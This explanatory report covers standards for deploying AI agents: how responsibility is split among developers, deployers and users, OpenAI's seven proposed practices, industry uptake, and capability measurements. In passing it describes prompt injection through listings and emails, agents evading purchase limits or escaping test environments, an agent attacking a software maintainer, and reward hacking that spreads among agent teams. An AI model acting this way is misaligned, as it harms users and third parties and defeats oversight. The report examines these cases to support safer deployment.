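# Best-practice standards for deploying AI agents: who agrees them, who applies them and how they are revised

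## Agents, the parties behind them and what a standard does

An AI agent is a software system, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps, uses tools to act on other systems, and works with limited human supervision. An agent asked to restock a kitchen can search for shops, compare prices, fill a basket and pay, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. An agent's mistake can move money or delete files before anyone has read its output. Since at least 2023, researchers, companies and governments have been trying to agree on how people should deploy agents and which party should take which precaution. They call the results best practices or standards, but these documents vary widely in how binding they are.

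### What an agent does

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper that proposes seven practices, gives the example of an assistant whose user asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. Suppose first that all goes well. The user types the goal. Software passes it to a language model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools the model can call, such as a web search, a grocer's ordering system and a payment service. The model produces a plan and a request to use the first tool. The software makes the call and returns the result. The model then adjusts the plan and requests the next call, and the loop repeats until the groceries are on their way or something stops it.

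The user chose the goal, and the assistant chose the steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the user's choice goal autonomy and the agent's choice solution autonomy. Solution autonomy makes an agent useful, but it also means that no one can list in advance everything the assistant might do to get cream cheese.

The line between agents and other software is a matter of convention. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus definition, and Shavit and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a firmer definition to choose the 30 products documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They required a system to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, manage at least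 three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and adapt to new tasks. An assistant that could only order flour would fail the last requirement. Excluding it makes sense for an index of general-purpose products but much less for a rule about payments, since an assistant that only orders flour can still overspend if it has a credit card.

How much harm an agent can do depends largely on its action-space, meaning the tools and permissions it has, and its autonomy, meaning how much it decides without a person. IMDA treats these separately, and each has a standard precaution. Least privilege limits the action-space by giving an agent only the access its task requires. The cheesecake assistant needs a grocery account and perhaps a prepaid card with fifty dollars on it, but not the user's savings account. Human approval limits autonomy by requiring a person to authorise an action,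 such as a payment, before the agent takes it.

Tight permissions rule out some useful work, and approval requests interrupt the person whose time the agent was supposed to save. Shavit and colleagues also warn that a user who must approve many decisions has less time to consider each one.

Both precautions matter more because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows hidden or hostile instructions in material it reads. The user's request and the text of a web page both reach the model as text, so the agent may follow a line buried in a product listing ("order ten and ship them to this address") as though the user had typed it. The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an email version in which a phishing message leads an email-monitoring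 agent to download malware.

The same guide describes a scenario similar to the cheesecake assistant's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted identity. With narrower permissions, the attacker could have done much less, though they could still have compromised the tool.

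### The parties

Five parties recur in discussions of agents. The model developer trains the AI model. The deployer builds or operates the agent on top of that model, and either offers it to users or uses it in its own business. The user starts a particular agent and gives it its goal. A tool provider supplies a service that the agent calls, such as the grocer's ordering system. An affected third party is anyone who bears the consequences of the agent's actions but did not build, deploy or start it, such as a neighbour who receives twelve cartons of eggs because the assistant entered the wrong address. Shavit and colleagues count tool providers among the third parties. IMDA treats them as a separate party, which fits the procurement scenario better because the tool was the entry point there.

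One company can hold several of these roles. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's services. OpenAI trained the model, so it is the model developer. It also runs the infrastructure that connects the model to tools, so it shares the deployer's role with the firm that designed the app and wrote its instructions. If that firm trains the model further on its own data, it also takes on part of the developer's role. The customer who asks the assistant to schedule a meeting is the user.

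Terminology varies between documents. Reed and colleagues point out that in the EU's AI Act, the "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, and the "deployer" is the party that uses it, whom most other writers would call the user.

Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. One developer's decision about how a model treats payments can therefore affect many shopping assistants at once, and a small deployer has little say in it. Research documenting who actually depends on whom remains underdeveloped, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

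### Why each party can blame another

In an example from Shavit and colleagues, an AI assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead of going to local shops, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model, and the deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval. The user could have chosen not to give purchasing power to a system commonly known to make mistakes, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the sale. Each party can therefore blame another, and in the worst case the loss falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented it.

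Part of the difficulty is that knowledge and control are spread across different parties. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use them. Deployers, often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about limitations that the developer found long before. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, write that a company can usually see only a step or two along the chain, a limit they call its "accountability horizon", and that typically no one controls the whole chain. They add that providers use their service terms to keep control over their technology while disclaiming liability for the results of its use.

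Blame for a failure tends to fall on the person closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a person who absorbs responsibility for a system over which they had limited control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Press coverage blamed the operators, although their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank.

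When an agent's action causes a loss, the user who clicked "approve" is the obvious person to hold responsible. If the assistant's message reads "Confirm purchase?" and doesn't say that the purchase is a flight to Tokyo, the approval step shifts the loss onto the user without giving them any real control.

Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They also propose that society agree on baseline best practices, meaning measures that prudent developers, deployers and users are expected to take. In the case of the plane ticket, one would ask whose failure to follow these practices allowed the purchase. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the practices from the standard of care, the legal test of what a reasonable party would have done, though they expect that courts might draw on the practices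 when deciding what that standard requires.

A baseline would also correct a bad incentive that Reed and colleagues describe. A company that monitors its agent closely collects evidence that could be used against it, so it has a reason to keep few records and plead ignorance. Once the baseline includes keeping logs, a company that keeps none fails to meet it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone complied. Reed and colleagues note that some risks arise from the way components interact and appear only in use. If the developer, deployer and user all met the baseline and the assistant still bought the ticket, no one can be blamed for deviating from it, but someone must still bear the loss. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible, while extending duties to the suppliers who helped to create the risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026)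 cautions that recording a downstream company as the owner of a system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *No One to Blame*, they argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave nobody answerable, however hard anyone tries. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived 20 diagnostic questions, each testing for one condition. They applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. Their material included an incident in which an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent had a constructed human identity, and its operator could not be identified.

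This is one illustration, drawn from three public documents. The argument is less bleak than the title suggests, since Nguyen and colleagues accept that a changed arrangement can make accountability possible again. A rule that every agent must have an identifiable operator would be such a change. The commercial shopping assistant is an easier case to start with because its deployer is an identifiable business.

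### Five things called a standard

A rule that an assistant must get the user's approval before spending more than fifty dollars could appear in any of five kinds of document. The consequences for a company that ignores the rule vary considerably with the kind of document.

| Kind | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company practice | The company itself | Its own staff; outsiders only through a contract | Internal correction, or a contract claim if the company promised the measure |
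| Official guidance | A government agency | Nobody directly | No penalty as such, though a regulator or court may take it into account |
| Consensus standard | A body open to interested parties, under set rules for balance, comment and appeal | Those who adopt it, or whose contracts or laws require it | Loss of the right to claim conformity, plus whatever the contract or law provides |
| Certification scheme | The scheme's owner, with assessors to apply it | Organisations that seek the certificate | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
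| Legal duty | A legislature, regulator or court | Everyone within its terms, willing or not | Fines, orders or damages |

Company practice is the quickest to write and the easiest to abandon. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, reads files without approval but by default requires it before editing a file or running a command. Tencent chose those defaults and lets users and organisations adjust them for each project. Outsiders often cannot find out what a company's practice is. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index. They looked only at public material and developers' replies, so a blank entry does not prove that the precaution is missing. But a customer can hardly hold a company to a rule it has never published.

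Official guidance usually carries no penalty for those who ignore it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and they disclaim liability to anyone who relies on their document. A business that lets an agent run its payroll does not break the law by ignoring this advice. Guidance has more influence when it comes from a regulator with enforcement powers. Reed and colleagues note that such regulators often state or imply that a firm which followed their guidance will only have to correct its practices for the future. Such guidance can soften a legal duty that is written as absolute.

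A consensus standard differs from guidance mainly in its procedure. Grocers, payment firms and consumer groups could all object to the fifty-dollar figure, and the standards body would have to deal with their objections before publishing. This takes time, and the Australian agency and its partners still describe the relevant standards for agents as immature. A law can give a finished standard legal force. Under the AI Act, for example, a high-risk system that meets the EU's standards, once those exist, will be presumed to comply with the Act.

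Certification adds an assessor, who finds that an organisation or product meets a stated version of a standard. The version and date matter because a deployer may switch its assistant to a new model soon after the assessment. Most schemes are voluntary, though a large customer may require the certificate. Legislators can also build certification into law, as the United Kingdom did for self-driving vehicles in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test.

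Legal duties apply without anyone's consent, but they differ in what they require. Some require a particular result, while others require only reasonable care. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and it argued that no human had decided to discriminate. As Reed and colleagues recount, the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence, holding that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. Where the duty is only to take reasonable care, as in negligence law, a company's precautions count in its favour. Whether careful deployers commonly use the fifty-dollar approval rule can therefore affect whether a company has to pay damages.

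### Three questions for every standard

The useful things to ask of any of these documents are who agreed it, who must apply it, and what makes it change.

It matters who agreed a standard because authors tend to see the problem from their own position. A developer writing alone may leave most of the work to deployers and users. Shavit and colleagues, most of them at a developer, wrote that AI developers neither can nor should settle these questions alone. A standard also has to specify who must apply it. The rule "purchases require approval" is incomplete because someone has to build the approval step, make the request intelligible and read it. Unless the standard assigns each of those jobs, the parties will have the same argument over the plane ticket again.

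A standard may be revised because of a fixed review date, a round of comments, an accident or a new capability. IMDA issued version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. Among other changes, the new version lists companies that provide platforms separately from those that build applications on them. New capabilities can also make an existing rule inadequate. A fifty-dollar threshold works tolerably for an assistant that places one order a week, but an assistant that can place a thousand forty-dollar orders in an afternoon would never trigger it.

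## OpenAI's 2023 proposal of seven practices for three parties

In December 2023, OpenAI published a white paper that was the first to set out in full the idea that an agent's developer, deployer and user should each have an agreed list of precautions to take. Shavit and colleagues wrote it when GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, so much of it concerns agents they expected but could not yet test.

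*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposes that at least one person or organisation, not just an AI system, should answer for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. The aim is to make harm from agents rarer and less severe as cheaply as possible, which requires someone who stands to lose when harm occurs. Direct harm means harm from what a particular agent does, such as buying the wrong ticket. It excludes effects that many agents produce together, such as lost jobs.

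In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk to OpenAI's online forum, Shavit (2024) illustrated the rule with a dispute involving Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount. The passenger sued after failing to get the refund. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible, and lost. The case was easy because one company ran the chatbot and sold the ticket. The cheesecake assistant that buys a flight to Japan is a harder case because the developer, deployer, user and airline could each have prevented the purchase. Shavit warned that when everyone could have acted, perhaps "nobody in particular feels like it was on them".

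An agreed baseline is meant to solve this by identifying the party that would have prevented the harm by following it. A deployer that kept poor records may have broken the baseline, but if better records would not have stopped the purchase, the decisive lapse was a different one.

Other writers had proposed making agents legal persons with compulsory insurance, or regulating particular kinds of systems. Shavit and colleagues saw these as responses to the same incentive problem. Legislators could require their baseline practices, insurers could write them into contracts, and courts could consult them.

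### The seven practices

Shavit explained that one finds the practices by imagining an agent going wrong and asking what anyone could reasonably have done to prevent it. The practices should not surprise people who have built or used such systems, and companies already used many of them in some form. The white paper links them to particular parties and lists the questions someone must answer before turning each practice into a rule.

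| Practice | Model developer | Deployer | User | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability for the task | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Tests the agent for its intended use | Tests it for their own use, if the deployer has not | |
| Limits and human approval | Can build limits into the model | Builds approval steps and blocks some actions | Approves actions; can set tighter limits | |
| Default behaviour | Trains cautious defaults | Adds defaults through instructions and features | Can overrule many defaults | |
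| Legibility | Can make the model's reasoning easier to follow | Shows the agent's reasoning and actions | Reads them and intervenes | |
| Automatic monitoring | | Provides a monitor | Can set up a separate one | |
| Attributability | | Could attach an identity to the agent | Answers for the agent once identified | Third parties can demand identification |
| Interruptibility | Makes shutting down a priority for the model | Ensures that the user can always stop the agent | Stops it when necessary | Compute provider can stop it as a last resort |

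Before giving an agent a task, the deployer or user should find out whether the agent can do it reliably. Small error rates matter because agents work through long sequences of steps. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time. At 99.9%, a 50-step task succeeds about 95% of the time, but a 500-step task succeeds only about 61% of the time.

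To be 95% confident that a step fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Shavit and colleagues suggest testing subtasks separately. One early deployer of an agent for troubleshooting Amazon's cloud services did this, with separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. If there are too many subtasks to test, the deployer can start with risky ones such as payments.

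In practice, steps are rarely independent. An assistant that checks its basket before paying can catch an earlier mistake. An assistant can also misunderstand the request and then carry out every later step correctly, as the one that bought the flight may have done when it searched, compared and paid. Tests of those subtasks would have missed the problem, which is a reason to also test the whole task under realistic conditions. The white paper leaves open how much testing is enough and which tests the developer should run instead of the deployer.

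Since testing cannot rule out rare failures, high-stakes actions need limits or approval. A deployer can require the user to authorise a payment, block an action altogether, or pause the agent after a set time until a person reviews its work. Shavit liked a questioner's suggestion that users set their own spending thresholds, as they might for cash withdrawals. He believed that no OpenAI system at the time could start a transaction without a review.

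An agent can sometimes get around limits on its actions. For example, an assistant that cannot buy a ticket but can send email might persuade a human travel agent to buy one. Shavit and colleagues proposed confining agents to monitored channels and isolating them in sandboxes, though they doubted that existing sandboxes would hold highly capable agents. They did not settle which actions should need approval, given how reliably a model performs each one, or how to stop reviewers from approving everything automatically. They mentioned minimum review times as one possible way to prevent automatic approval.

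Default behaviour covers preferences the user doesn't state. Someone who asks an agent to buy cheesecake supplies will rarely mention that they don't want to spend two thousand dollars. A developer can train the model to assume that users would rather not spend money, to choose the least disruptive way of reaching a goal, and to ask when the answer might change its next action. A deployer can add similar instructions. An assistant that asks too many questions is tiresome, and the answers may reveal private information. It is also unresolved whether the developer or the deployer is responsible when a model lacks a default that shopping requires, since the developer may never have intended the model to run a shopping agent.

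Users can notice an agent's mistakes only if its activity is legible to them. The deployer can show them a ledger of the agent's actions and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. A ledger doesn't interrupt the user, so it can cover many more actions than an approval step can. But the user reads it after the agent has acted, so Shavit and colleagues would rely on the ledger alone only for actions that are easier to reverse than those requiring approval. Buying a non-refundable ticket, for example, clearly needs approval.

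An agent's chain of thought is a less dependable record than the ledger of its actions. By 2023, researchers had found that models sometimes do not rely on the reasoning they write, and a model asked to justify itself afterwards is likely to invent an explanation. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* raises the questions of whether deployers should have to disclose this reasoning and whether agents should have to reason in ordinary language so that people can audit them.

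An agent may write thousands of words for each action, more than any user will read. A second AI system can read them instead and flag anything that doesn't fit the user's goal, such as an international flight in a plan to bake a cake. Shavit considered this automatic monitoring in many ways the most promising of the seven practices. Using the agent's own model as the monitor could double the cost of running the agent, and deployers competing on price may be tempted to skimp on monitoring. A smaller model costs less but may miss mistakes, although recognising a bad action may be easier than producing a good one.

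The monitor can also share the agent's weaknesses. A prompt injection that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text, in which case nobody receives a warning. An audience member proposed letting users choose a model from a different company to check the work, and Shavit agreed that independent reviewers would catch more errors. How a deployer can verify a monitor is still an open question, particularly when the agent is much more capable than the monitor.

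Attributability is mainly for cases in which the user or deployer cannot be relied on to prevent harm, such as a criminal using an agent to run a scam. Each agent could carry an identifier, similar to a business registration, linking it to the person or company behind it. A bank or airline could require this identifier before a high-stakes transaction, while agents doing ordinary work could remain anonymous. Shavit and colleagues do not say who must issue the identifiers. Shavit later suggested that deployers should probably do this, using cryptographic keys and adapting the certificate system that already identifies websites. Criminals would have strong reasons to forge identities, and the victim of a hack may have no chance to ask for an identifier. The main open question is how society could verify agents' identities in practice.

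The last practice is interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent. A user should be able to halt one kind of action, for example by revoking access to a payment card, or shut the agent down completely. Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If it has invited two of five people to a meeting when the user stops it, those two still expect the meeting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare a fallback before it begins, such as a script that tells the invitees what has happened. Shutting down an agent must also stop any subagents it has started.

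If the user can't or won't stop a harmful agent, the deployer or the company operating the hardware might have to. Either could be partly responsible for serious continuing harm that it could have stopped. To intervene, a hardware operator needs some idea of what its customers are running, which puts their privacy at risk. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" leaves open when an outsider may shut down someone else's agent and who is responsible when nobody can.

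### What the authors declined to settle

The table shows who could carry out each practice, but Shavit and colleagues explicitly declined to prescribe who should be liable. Their example is an agent that makes medical diagnoses. In a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the user, who is a doctor. If a company sells the same kind of agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool, more should perhaps fall on the company that built the app. The duties may differ even for identical software because consumers, unlike doctors, usually cannot judge a diagnosis.

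"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also leaves aside how to divide a duty when several companies share one role. In its scheduling-assistant example, OpenAI and the app's designer are both deployers, so a rule that the deployer provides monitoring leaves unclear which company must do it.

The list omits how to train a capable model that follows its user's goals. The authors thought that methods were changing too quickly for best practices to emerge soon, and that a developer could not guarantee a model's behaviour to the companies building on it. The list also omits agent cybersecurity. The authors discussed prompt injection as a threat to monitors, but none of the seven practices sets out how to protect an agent from hijacking. They expected this to be a significant problem and called for new practices to address it. They also warned that the seven practices together would not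 fully control the risks of the AI systems of 2023, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones.

A baseline for individual parties also does not deal well with failures that affect many agents at once. Shavit and colleagues imagine a lender whose chatbots fail on 1% of loan applications, with a few employees to handle those cases. A fault in something the chatbots all share then disables them all, and lending stops. The staffing was reasonable for ordinary failures, and extra staff would have been hard to justify for such a rare failure.

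### Uptake since 2023

The 2025 AI Agent Index gives some indication of how far companies have taken up these ideas, although Staufer and colleagues did not design it to test the seven practices. They used AI models to find 95 candidate products and selected 30. Twelve were chat applications, five were browser agents and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks. Seven researchers completed 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total. Each researcher completed particular fields for all the products, which helped keep the judgements consistent.

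They did not test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The results describe the market at the end of 2025.

Information was missing most often about safety. The researchers found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with about 8% of the other entries. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had a system card (a published safety report) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. All four were among the 13 most autonomous agents, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. The developers of the other nine disclosed no safety evaluations of the agents themselves.

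Controls that customers can see did better. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four others could run autonomously but had no documented stop option, and on some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Ten agents showed detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and another six showed summaries of their reasoning. Four browser agents asked for approval before risky steps such as payments, but Perplexity's Comet carried on by itself once the user had started it.

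This pattern partly confirms a prediction Shavit made in 2024. He expected reputation to encourage some of the practices without regulation, because users annoyed by an agent's mistakes would tell other people. Market pressure seems to have done much less to produce safety evaluations, whose absence is harder to notice than a missing stop button.

Third parties have benefited least, which is unsurprising since they aren't the customers. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI system. Six agents identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify their source.

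A blank entry does not necessarily mean that a precaution is missing, but under the 2023 proposal's reasoning, secrecy is itself a problem. A customer choosing between two shopping assistants cannot tell which deployer tested its payment step, and someone harmed by one of them may have to sue to find out who failed to meet the baseline.

OpenAI's own later rules address different problems from the 2023 proposal. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers severe risks from OpenAI's most advanced models, in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Severe harm includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage,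 which is far more serious than everyday agent errors such as buying an unwanted plane ticket.

The framework's section on allocating responsibility divides it between two OpenAI companies, one responsible for compliance in the United States and the other, based in Ireland, for compliance in the EU. The framework doesn't specify what an outside deployer must test, which actions need a user's approval or who must be able to stop an agent, so a firm building a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model would learn little from it about its own duties. These omissions are understandable in a document written to satisfy laws addressed to model developers. OpenAI (2026) described the framework as a public account of specific regulatory obligations, and kept its separate Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

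OpenAI came closer to the 2023 scheme in October 2026, when it published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It urged governments to require frontier developers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control, and added a fourth group, inference providers, which host and run models. The proposal followed incidents in which OpenAI's own agents had broken out of their test environments. It concerns security, which the seven practices had left out, and OpenAI now sought legislation, whereas in the white paper it had hoped for agreement.

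### The developer as drafter

OpenAI had an interest in where these duties fell, and a sceptic could fairly conclude that it had written a list of things for its customers to do. In his talk, Shavit placed four of the seven practices (approval, legibility, monitoring and attributability) mainly with the deployer, and only default behaviour mainly with the model developer. The white paper also excludes training methods, the part of the process that a developer controls most directly.

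*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in existing liability rules, under which the person who approves an agent's last step can be held liable, while the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error cannot. A party that faces no liability has less reason to invest in prevention. Deployers may also lack the means to compensate for a weak model. Staufer and colleagues observe that a business using a platform such as HubSpot's cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and that HubSpot leaves safeguards specific to each agent largely to the customer. OpenAI's tool for building agents likewise offers safeguards as optional modules.

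There is still a good case for giving deployers substantial duties. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) notes that organisations decide whether to deploy a system and how much authority to give it. The deployer of the shopping assistant connected it to a payment service, and the developer may not have known. On this view, the deployer's liability should take the form of controls applied before the agent acts. These can be light for an agent that only reads information but must be heavier for one that can change things.

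Shavit and colleagues anticipated concerns about who was drafting the practices. They wrote that AI developers cannot and should not answer these questions alone, and that they hoped to start a discussion without biasing its outcome. Shavit gave two further reasons for involving others: OpenAI is often not the deployer, and it did not know the answers. Alongside the paper, OpenAI launched a programme of research grants of $10,000 to $100,000, which has since closed.

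This reply seems sincere, but it addresses the process and leaves the list unchanged. Whoever writes the first draft influences what everyone else argues about, even when they ask for comments. In OpenAI's favour, the company is often a deployer too, so many of the duties it proposed would apply to its own products. The more serious weakness is that none of the seven practices clearly requires a developer to tell deployers how reliably its model handles payments, or in what conditions it tends to fail. Shavit and colleagues list the division of testing between developers and deployers as an open question, and a firm answer would resolve much of this objection.

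Others have made little progress on the wider question of how to allocate responsibility. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) considers whether responsibility for an agent's harmful acts lies with its owner, the framework developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer, or the company that trained the model. It leaves the question unresolved, more than two years after OpenAI's proposal.

### Agreement for each more capable class of systems

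Shavit and colleagues wrote that if AI capabilities kept advancing rapidly, society might have to agree on new best practices for each more capable class of systems. Some practices on their own list could stop working as agents improve. A ban on purchases fails once an agent can persuade someone else to make them, and a user can't check an agent's reasoning once it is too long to read. A deployer following last year's baseline could therefore be taking precautions that no longer prevent harm. Repeated agreement would also give companies a reason to adopt newer precautions quickly, since the old ones would no longer count as prudent.

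OpenAI has since revised its own position in line with this expectation. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considers its original Preparedness Framework, largely written in the month the white paper appeared, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. In September 2026 it took up part of the subject that the white paper had set aside. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers initial guidelines for documenting safety before a developer continues a frontier training run, and the company expects to revise them as it learns more. The guidelines cover risks during training, so they still don't establish how far a deployer can trust the finished model.

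The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a more definite schedule. OpenAI must assess the framework at least once every 12 months, taking account of new capabilities, incidents, changes in the law and new industry best practices, and must publish an explanation of any material change within 30 days. These are useful commitments, but OpenAI's legal department runs the process, its boards oversee it, and deployers, users and third parties have no vote.

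Shavit and colleagues had in mind an agreement that would include those parties, but they proposed no procedure for it. They did not say who would convene the discussion, how anyone would recognise a new class of systems, or whether a shopping assistant already in use would have to meet the new baseline. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested a starting point for safety standards shared among AI developers, with safeguards to be demonstrated again at each capability threshold. That would tie revision to what models can do, but deployers and users would still have to work out what each new threshold requires of them.

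## How growing capability changes what each practice achieves

Shavit and colleagues had few measurements when they predicted that good practice would need repeated revision. Researchers have since tested agents enough to check that prediction for each practice. Some of the seven practices now achieve less than they did in 2023, while automatic monitoring probably achieves more. In several cases, a different party now does the work.

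### Suitability tests and longer tasks

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success varies with the time people take. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model has a 50% chance of success. GPT-4, the model behind most agents when the white paper appeared, has a horizon of a few minutes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

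In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its tests, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, agents handle tasks ten times as long after a year. Each annual review, such as those OpenAI has promised for its framework, would therefore cover agents very different from those considered in the previous review.

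A shopping assistant that fails half the time is not useful, so a deployer needs to know the horizon at a higher success rate. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes. In METR's model, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons imply that *b* is about 0.8. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute.

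That last number is an extrapolation, and nobody should rely on it. But short tasks may not be as safe as they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises as tasks lengthen from two minutes to thirty. A deployer therefore can't assume that an agent will be much more reliable on a five-minute purchase than on a half-hour one.

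The measurements have also become less certain as the models have improved. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described its recently enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that few of the tasks were hard enough to separate the best models. Cotra, who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that forecasts she had made in January already looked much too conservative in March. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human task times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

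Cheating makes the figures even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test. METR detected such cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same setup.

Models also perform better on benchmarks than at work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on its own real tasks. None met the standard it expects of an employee, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are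 Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues against forecasts of very fast progress and compares different kinds of task, so the exact ratios matter less than the direction of the gap.

This makes the deployer's own testing more important than it was in 2023, because a developer's headline result is a poor guide to performance on a particular job. Testing is also more expensive. A deployer can run a payment step 3,000 times to look for rare failures, but few could run 3,000 week-long tasks and check every result. Deployers will have to test the risky steps thoroughly and the whole task much less often, and rely on other practices for whatever the tests miss.

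### Agents tested alone and agents in groups

Most suitability tests examine one agent at a time, which can mislead a deployer who plans to run many together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this problem by looking at reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The 17 preregistered experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each session that submitted work counted as one agent.

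Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent was honest if it reported the fault or submitted correct code that failed, and cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

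The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the team instructions also included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 solitary agents to cheat. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and gives a fairer comparison. The effect was still very large, with 44% of agents cheating when the record contained none and 96% when it contained one.

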